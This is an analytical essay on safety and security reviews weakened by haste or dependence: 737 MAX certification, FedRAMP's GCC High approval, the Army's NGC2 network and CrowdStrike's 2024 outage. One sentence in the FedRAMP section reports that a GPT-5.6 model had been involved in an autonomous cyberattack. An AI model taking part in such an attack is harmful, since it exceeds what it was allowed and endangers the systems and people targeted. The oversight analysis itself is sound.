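A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and an airworthiness certificate approves each individual aircraft. The FAA grants the type certificate but lets manufacturers do much of the checking under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. At Boeing, certain employees serve as the FAA's authorized representatives, examining their colleagues' designs and test results and deciding whether these meet the rules. An FAA office in Seattle supervises them.

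Delegation has practical advantages, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee of outside experts appointed by the transportation secretary also defended the system in January 2020. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that the agency published a plan in May 2020 to address the problems the committee had identified.

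The drawback is that the representatives' pay and careers depend on the company they are checking. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee found four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to pass important information to the FAA. Not all of these broke a rule, which is a more serious criticism of the system than of the individuals, because a representative could follow every rule and still leave the FAA uninformed.

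### How the software changed

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings than those on earlier 737s, which could make the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When MCAS detected too steep an angle, it tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

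MCAS measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air with a vane on the outside of the fuselage, called an angle-of-attack sensor. The MAX had one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push an aircraft in normal flight towards the ground.

The early version of MCAS was less dangerous because it was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres and could not move the stabilizer far. Flight tests then revealed a handling problem at low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect and must move further. Managers approved a redesign in March 2016.

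| | Early design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | High | High and low |
| What could trigger it | A steep angle together with strong acceleration | A steep angle alone |
| Largest single movement of the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures | Complete | Not repeated |

MCAS could act again after a pilot corrected it, and each push that the pilot did not fully reverse added to the one before. Boeing had assumed that repeated activation would be no worse than a single one. It told the FAA in December 2018 that its rules had not required a new analysis.

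Boeing had several reasons to re-examine MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the simulator test.

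The FAA lacked information it needed to notice what Boeing had missed. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

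Lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing analysis, because Boeing did not receive the type certificate until 11 months after the redesign. The analysis would probably have cost little, but acting on it might have been expensive, because it could have led to a design with two sensors, closer attention from the FAA, or the simulator training that Boeing had promised its customers they would not need.

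### The first crash and the decision to keep flying

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor. It gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next morning MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board.

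Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors, including the sensor's calibration, the incomplete maintenance report, the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAXs. Boeing had discovered this in August 2017 but planned to wait until the launch of a larger model in 2020 to fix it. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the crash.

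On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Officials had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference, though keeping it would have caused no harm or delay. Boeing described the software to airlines three days later, after many had asked.

Boeing had already begun to redesign MCAS. A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in late November that the fix might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA expected it by July 2019 and had to decide whether to let the MAX fly until then.

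The FAA let the MAX keep flying after its staff estimated on 3 December that, without a fix, the plane would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired.

Most of the 15 forecast crashes would have happened long after July, so the forecast was a weaker case for grounding than it seems. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 MAXs flying for seven months would add up to 175 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%, or perhaps 4% if the estimate allowed for the fleet growing slowly. According to press reports, American and Southwest later lost $50,000 to $67,000 a day on each grounded aircraft. At that rate, grounding 300 aircraft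 until July would have cost airlines $3 billion to $4 billion. That is hundreds of millions of dollars for each death avoided, far more than regulators usually ask an industry to spend.

The decision to keep flying was defensible if the FAA's estimate was right, but the estimate was hard to reconcile with the crash that had prompted it. The MAX had entered service 17 months before that crash, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft by then. Even if all 240 had flown from the first day, they would have had less than 350 years of service between them. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was under 4%, so either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the rate was far too low.

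One crash is too little evidence to estimate a precise rate. But at one crash per 350 years, the chance of another before July would have been about 40%, and a grounding would have been easy to justify. The House committee particularly criticized the assumption about pilots. The FAA could reply that its directive had reminded crews what to do, though the agency did not know about Boeing's simulator test. FAA officials seem to have preferred the first explanation, because in February 2019 they described Lion Air to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

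The FAA also had options short of grounding the fleet. It could have required more training or stopped new deliveries until Boeing fixed the software. Instead, it let flights continue almost as before, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

### The second crash

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS activated four times during the flight. The crew cut power to the stabilizer but could not move it by hand at high speed. After power was restored, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure that the FAA had relied on as a temporary safeguard was much harder to carry out than the written steps suggested.

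Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and an electrical fault in the sensor that they traced to the aircraft's production. American and French investigators agreed about MCAS but thought that a bird or another object had probably hit the sensor and that the crew's handling had contributed to the crash.

The day after the crash, the FAA announced that it had no data to justify action. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, partly because the two crashes looked similar, and the FAA followed on 13 March. In 2023, the inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. Waiting for data is usually a good habit, but in the meantime the FAA let the MAX fly without evidence of its safety comparable to the evidence it required for a grounding.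 The inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

### What Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing's first defence was that MCAS and a trained pilot formed a single system, so the pilot was the backup if the sensor failed. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, took the same view. He told committee staff that the single sensor and the missing reassessment had not raised serious concerns after the Lion Air crash, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. But Boeing had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, told Congress that this omission was a "huge error".

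Both organizations also maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General largely agreed in its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, but found that the process had left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In July 2020, according to the transport journal AJOT, Republican leaders in the House had similarly argued that the FAA had followed its process but had to re-examine the assumptions behind it.

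Unlike most cases of skipped checks, the MAX went through certification without a waiver or a request for an emergency exception. But the certification did not cover the most dangerous version of the software.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they detected a high angle of attack. In January 2020 it reversed its position and recommended simulator training. A year later, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

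The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Republicans as well as Democrats criticized Boeing and the FAA. The following month, staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests during the recertification and that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general. The FAA objected that some of the allegations were unsubstantiated.

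### The reform law and its deadline

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including their assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA must approve the employees a company chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and can penalize managers who interfere with them.

The law also barred the FAA, after 27 December 2022, from certifying any airliner without a crew-alerting system that displays faults in order of importance. Most modern airliners have one. The 737 does not, because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The rule was a response to the two crashes, in which the pilots faced a confusing mass of warnings. Models already in service could keep flying, and Boeing had two years to finish certifying the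 smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10.

By mid-2022 it was clear that Boeing might miss the date. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, warned that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help. Boeing's best argument was that installing the new system on only some MAX models could reduce safety by confusing pilots who switched between them. Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed any change. A senator proposed an extension to September 2024, but in late December Congress instead exempted any aircraft whose maker had applied for certification before the law passed, and set no new end date.

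In exchange, Congress required two smaller improvements across the MAX fleet: a better way of handling false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. These requirements were a reasonable compromise because they also addressed part of the problem on existing aircraft. The open-ended exemption is harder to defend, because a company that expects Congress to move a deadline has less reason to meet it. Boeing had known the deadline for two years, and the threatened cancellation was its own decision.

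The extra time turned out to be far longer than anyone had publicly requested. Werner (2026), in *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*, reported the approval of the MAX 7 in August 2026, and the MAX 10 followed on 20 October. Boeing spent part of that time on other problems, such as an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. It no longer had to design and test a new alerting system, and nobody can know whether it could also have done so in those four years.

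### Delegation since 2025

After the second crash, the FAA took back the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate to each new MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAXs a month. The inspector general later found weaknesses in how the agency monitored production of the 737 and 787, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

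Delegation has nevertheless expanded again. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to use its own representatives for three years. That September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA argued that this would give its inspectors more time to watch the factory. Alternating is a sensible way to return the work, because the FAA can compare the aircraft that Boeing approves with those its own inspectors approve, and withdraw the permission if they differ. But these checks are for faults in individual aircraft, and MCAS was a fault in the design.

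The MAX 10 had a more thorough review than the first MAX. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements, which now include the 2022 exemption. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights and fitted the improved angle-of-attack system. Shortly before approval, the FAA examined a software problem that could affect automated navigation when a pilot abandons a landing, and decided it was not a safety concern. Outsiders cannot easily judge that decision, but this time the agency at least knew about the problem before approving the aircraft.

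Boeing has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10. WestJet, a Canadian airline, is due to receive the first in 2027, according to Werner's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (2026). The deadlines for the two improvements that Congress required in 2022 run from the date of the approval. Newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash, to add them to the MAXs they already fly.

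## Government software approved before its security was known

American government agencies have been able to start using cloud services, which run on a company's computers and reach users over the internet, while the government's central security review of them is still under way. Airlines, by contrast, could not carry passengers on the 737 MAX until the FAA had certified it. The security review of Microsoft's GCC High cloud service lasted nearly five years, and by the end so many agencies relied on the service that the reviewers felt unable to refuse it.

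### How agencies approve a cloud service

Before a federal agency uses a computer system, one of its officials must grant an authorization to operate. In doing so, the official formally accepts the system's remaining security risks on the agency's behalf, but does not guarantee that the system is safe.

At first, agencies examined cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same rules differently. In 2011 the Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to examine each service once for all of them. Congress put the program into law in late 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, runs it.

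GCC High had to pass three reviews. An outside assessor checked it against federal standards. An agency that wanted to use it did the same and granted it an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff then examined the whole package. The agency could use the service as soon as it finished its own review. Meanwhile, FedRAMP listed the service as "in process" on a public website where other agencies look for software.

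The company being assessed chooses and pays its outside assessor. This is a conflict of interest much like that of the Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft for the government. GSA told the news outlet ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they would not put in their official reports, which suggests that its staff did not entirely trust those reports.

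### Five years of review

GCC High is a set of email and office services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the review of GCC High from internal memos, emails, minutes and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors. Microsoft acknowledged the long dispute but blamed FedRAMP for it, and GSA did not answer questions about the case.

In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. Only US citizens could maintain the department's systems unless it granted a waiver, and its specialists believed GCC High could meet its security needs. The department also considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres.

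The package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams of the route that data takes between servers, with the points where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, the reviewers could not tell whether an intruder might find readable data somewhere along the way. Microsoft said that drawing this for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked to start with email alone. Months later the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happened. Two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information either, according to a former reviewer. (Kratos says that Microsoft supplied every diagram FedRAMP's rules required.)

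The exchange continued this way until 2023, when Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other officials. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, felt he had support to be strict. In October he ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. His staff had spent 480 hours on GCC High and held 18 technical sessions with the company.

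One person working full time could do 480 hours of work in 12 weeks, but the review had taken three and a half years, so most of that time was spent waiting. Microsoft could have ended the wait by sending the diagrams, or FedRAMP could have refused approval much earlier.

That December John Bergin, Microsoft's representative, told a meeting that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of Justice and the assessor. Rogers supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work. She had a personal stake in the outcome, because without FedRAMP's approval she would be the official answerable for any serious hack. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.)

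By the summer of 2024 other agencies had adopted GCC High, taking the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that it met federal standards. Defence contractors such as Boeing were using it too. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft had marketed GCC High as meeting them. Some contractors worried about losing their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

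FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and found basic problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

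### Dependence as an emergency

The team wrote in its summary that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". The urgency was real by then, but the early deployment had created it. A refusal at the beginning of 2020 would have kept one department in its old data centres for longer, whereas by the end of 2024 it threatened to disrupt several agencies and part of the defence industry.

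Having more users does not by itself make refusal a mistake, because each user also has data at risk. Suppose that leaving a product costs an agency 10, and that staying exposes it to an expected loss of 15 from hacking. With one agency, refusal costs 10 and saves 15. With 20 agencies, it costs 200 and saves 300, so refusal is still right. That changes only if leaving gets harder for each agency, perhaps because it has closed its old data centre and retrained its staff. If the cost of leaving rises to 25 per agency, refusal costs 500 and still saves only 300. Anyone who argues for approval because agencies depend on a product therefore needs to show how hard it is to leave, not just how many users there are.

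The government's dependence on GCC High also shifted the burden of proof. In 2020 Microsoft had to show that the product was secure. Four years later FedRAMP needed a reason strong enough to justify the disruption of rejecting it. FedRAMP had mostly unanswered questions, so Microsoft benefited from not having supplied the evidence.

FedRAMP may not have had to choose between approving GCC High and disrupting the agencies that used it. Agencies had already used the product for years without FedRAMP authorization, so a refusal would not necessarily have made them stop immediately. FedRAMP could have given Microsoft a final deadline for the evidence and given agencies a year or two to move if Microsoft missed it. It could also have tried to limit its approval to existing users. Instead, full authorization made the product easier to sell to agencies that did not yet depend on it and so faced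 no emergency.

ProPublica does not report that anyone has hacked GCC High through the gaps that worried the reviewers. In 2025, however, it revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. Justice officials learned of this from the news, although the department's citizenship rule was one reason they had looked at GCC High. Microsoft says it told some officials about the practice before 2020 but admits that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice.

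### Microsoft's defence

Bergin called FedRAMP's requests a "rock fetching exercise", because no standard defined what the diagrams should contain and reviewers could always find something missing. That is a fair complaint about any reviewer who cannot say what would be enough, but FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same kind of detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its systems, partly because the company had built them on decades-old code. If they are right, the diagrams were hard to draw because the system was hard to understand, which is a good reason to worry about its security.

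Microsoft's better argument is that FedRAMP was far too slow. FedRAMP (2025) said that in late 2024 it was "a program operating in crisis". Its final reviews took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and the program planned to complete only 50 the following year. A company starting from scratch could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

An agency that waited that long might have to keep using an older, less secure system. Letting agencies use a service during the review was therefore sensible, but the permission needed a time limit. If it had lapsed after a year without an answer from Microsoft, FedRAMP would have had to decide while far fewer organizations relied on GCC High.

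### The Army's battlefield network

An Army official raised some of the same worries much sooner about a new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with one that connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. The Army justifies hurrying by arguing that the side that finds and hits targets fastest will win. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called "not moving fast enough" the biggest risk.

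On 18 July 2025, the Army announced the prototype award to a team led by the weapons company Anduril (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The deal was worth $100 million, and the team included the data company Palantir. Anduril boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. In September, artillery crews in Colorado used it to fire 26 live missions, alongside crews with the old equipment.

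On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorizing the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in a memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the faults. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some applications from other companies. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws still to be examined. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

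After the memo leaked, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the company put protections in place quickly. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told reporters that the fix was to turn on features the company's Lattice software already had.

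Overall, this looks like a check that worked. Chiulli reported the faults seven weeks after the award, while the Army was trying the prototype with one division on a training range. Prototypes are meant to reveal faults. The soldiers also still had their old equipment, so the Army could have stopped with little disruption.

The claim that the faults were soon fixed is harder to assess because it comes from the Army and the companies. Luckey's explanation is plausible for the missing access controls and logs, which a developer might leave out of an early version, but it does not explain what happened to the flaws in other companies' applications. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), Army testers who evaluated the system in January and February 2026 still listed a review of its vulnerabilities as a subject for later tests.

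Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal's reaction is more worrying than the faults. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should raise such concerns in conversation. Talking is faster, and Chiulli could have done both. But a conversation leaves no record for an auditor, and Obadal's remark may make the next official who finds a serious fault more reluctant to write it down.

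### NGC2 in 2026

Security checks on NGC2 seem to have improved since the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it, and the scans continue afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Quick, repeated checks like these suit software that changes every few weeks. But the Army still does most of the checking itself, and the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has lost much of its staff since May 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

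In June 2026 the Army chose Lattice as the common data layer for the whole network, under a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a parallel version with another Army division, will help install Anduril's version.

The largest test came a month later, when about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert. Equipment overheated and connections failed fairly often, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. The Army declared the test a success and said it was ready to give the system to more units, though it might drop some components.

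GAO, the congressional auditor, found in August that the Army had no detailed schedule for doing this and no estimate of the total cost. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to produce both. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The first division's equipment cost over $1 billion, so 11 divisions at that price would cost more than $11 billion, although lighter divisions should be cheaper. In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

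The Army is also giving up its fallback. In September 2026 III Armored Corps began receiving two of the network's four layers, the computing equipment and the communications links, and its soldiers are turning in the older network, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). Running both networks indefinitely would be expensive and a burden on soldiers, but a corps that has turned in its old equipment cannot go back to it the same day, as the artillery crews could have done in 2025. If an official now rated the network "very high risk", commanders could correctly reply that they had nothing else to use.

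### More approvals with fewer staff

Around December 2024, at about the time FedRAMP authorized GCC High, its board let reviewers stop trying to eliminate all risk and focus on giving agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The program then cleared its backlog. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 131 authorizations under its traditional rules, compared with just over 350 in its first 13 years. GSA estimated that an authorization now took about five weeks.

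FedRAMP did this with far fewer people. During the same year, its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million and it lost about 50 people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). It was down to 20 employees in July and had 28 by September.

Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP had become little more than a rubber stamp. The numbers alone do not prove this, since many of the 131 services had been stuck in the queue, and the GCC High case suggests that much of the old delay was time spent waiting. The change in FedRAMP's purpose is stronger evidence. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". That leaves agencies to judge security themselves, but they often lack the staff and so rely on the companies and the assessors those companies pay.

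FedRAMP hopes automation will make up for some of this. Under a new process called FedRAMP 20x, companies supply measurements of how their security performs instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that all providers could use it. The measurements could be better than the old paperwork, which described a system at one moment and soon went out of date. FedRAMP still needs engineers who can tell whether the measurements cover the right things. In January, Waterman announced plans to recruit some, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026* (2026).

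### A priority lane for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. GSA (2025) listed the conditions, including agency demand and the ability to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. Unlike Britain's priority lane for protective equipment, this scheme had published criteria. The two-month condition also puts pressure on applicants to have their evidence ready, which FedRAMP never managed with GCC High. But agencies can want a product even when waiting for it would do little harm.

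In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks before. A review of how a cloud service protects data may be little help in predicting what a new model inside it will do. FedRAMP has also been moving towards letting companies notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission first. This gets security fixes to users sooner, but it could also let companies release a much more capable model under an old approval.

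Agencies can now also commit to products earlier. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs said companies could win its cloud contracts before getting FedRAMP certification (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This lets newer companies compete, but a department that has signed a contract has a reason to want the product to pass, as the Justice Department did.

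The AI company Perplexity received the first full 20x certification for moderately sensitive data in the autumn of 2026. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process by November, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). ChatGPT and more than 20 other services held pilot certifications, which FedRAMP had granted before it finished the rules. FedRAMP said agencies were already using such products widely but that it lacked the data to show how widely. In July, its public marketplace stopped showing how many agencies had reused each authorization, according to FedRAMP's record of changes. If reviewers later find a serious fault in one of these products, they may not know how many agencies would have to stop using it.

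## Urgent security updates: CrowdStrike and the patching rush of 2026

An agency that waits for a new cloud service to pass its security review can usually keep using its old system. Waiting for a security update is riskier, because the system already in use has the flaw, and attackers who know about it could break in before the update arrives. But an update can also be faulty. On 19 July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

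### Exposure and faulty updates

Testing an update before installing it can catch faults, but it leaves a company exposed to attack for longer. Suppose an update has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the company's computers, which would cost $400,000. The expected cost of installing it untested is $2,000. If the flaw it fixes has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of being used in an attack that would cost $2 million, each day of testing also has an expected cost of $2,000. A one-day test that catches every fault would therefore break even.

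If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100, a day of testing costs $20,000 and the company should install the update immediately. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, testing costs $200 a day and the company can afford to test for a week. The decision depends mostly on the chance of an attack, which is usually what people know least about.

A staged release is often better than either choice. The company, or the software's maker, installs the update on a small group of computers first and on the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If 5% of the computers get it four hours before the rest, a fault costs $100 on average instead of $2,000, and the extra exposure costs about $330. The total is about $430, provided the fault shows up within four hours.

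### CrowdStrike's fast route

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see much of what other programs do. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer instead of a single program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its Falcon software. New versions go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification programme. Threat updates are small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, which the installed software reads. Because these files contain data, not program code, CrowdStrike could send them out without a new version or a new certification.

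The faster route is justified because a rule against a new kind of attack may be useless if it arrives weeks late. But data can also crash a program that is not ready for it. Microsoft's certification tests used the rule files that existed at the time, so they did not cover later ones. Similarly, the 737 MAX's certification did not cover the most dangerous version of its software.

### The missing input

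In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs to compare, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing input.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. The software had a list of only 20 values, so it tried to read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers got stuck restarting. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million.

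CrowdStrike had tested the rule type several times, but none of the tests checked the 21st input. The automated tests were a fixed set of 12 cases that all used a wildcard there, as did the first rules the company sent to customers, which worked. A separate program checked new rules before release, but it relied on the same faulty definition, so it also expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the first rule of this type, but it did not run each later rule in the software before sending it out. Five months without a crash were therefore no evidence about the 21st input, however reassuring they seemed.

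Delaying the update by a few hours would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes it as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike had designed the route for urgent updates, but this routine one took the same route without anyone having to argue that it could not wait.

The most important missing check was a staged release. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, so a small test group would have revealed the fault quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

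CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but recovery took customers much longer because people had to repair many of the others by hand, one at a time. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were online again.

### What CrowdStrike changed

On the day of the failure, CrowdStrike wrote a fix that checks whether the number of inputs a rule type expects matches the number the software supplies, and it was using the fix in production eight days later. By then it had also added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the input list. Neither check would have noticeably slowed threat updates.

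CrowdStrike also began testing every new rule and trying specific values in every field instead of relying on wildcards. New rules now go to a test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a pause after each to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where they receive threat updates. Waiting leaves them exposed for longer, but a hospital that cannot tolerate a crash may reasonably prefer that. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

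### More flaws than anyone can test for

AI tools have since greatly increased the pressure to update. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in a year, over twice the total for 2025, and had found most of them with AI's help. These figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, as quoted by Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. AI is not the only cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that organizations have also been clearing backlogs and looking closely at open-source software they used to ignore.

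Microsoft was fixing around 100 flaws a month in late 2025. It had fixed more than 5,100 in 2026 by 10 November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Monthly release in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Rated critical | Already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | At least 974 | 113 | 2 |
| October | More than 1,400 | At least 78 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 63 | 1 |

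Corporate security teams often test updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software. AI has made finding flaws much quicker, but according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026), testing and installing the fixes still takes a lot of human work. A team with ten times as many fixes and the same staff has to test each one less thoroughly, take longer, or decide which ones can wait.

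### Testing the claim with a base rate

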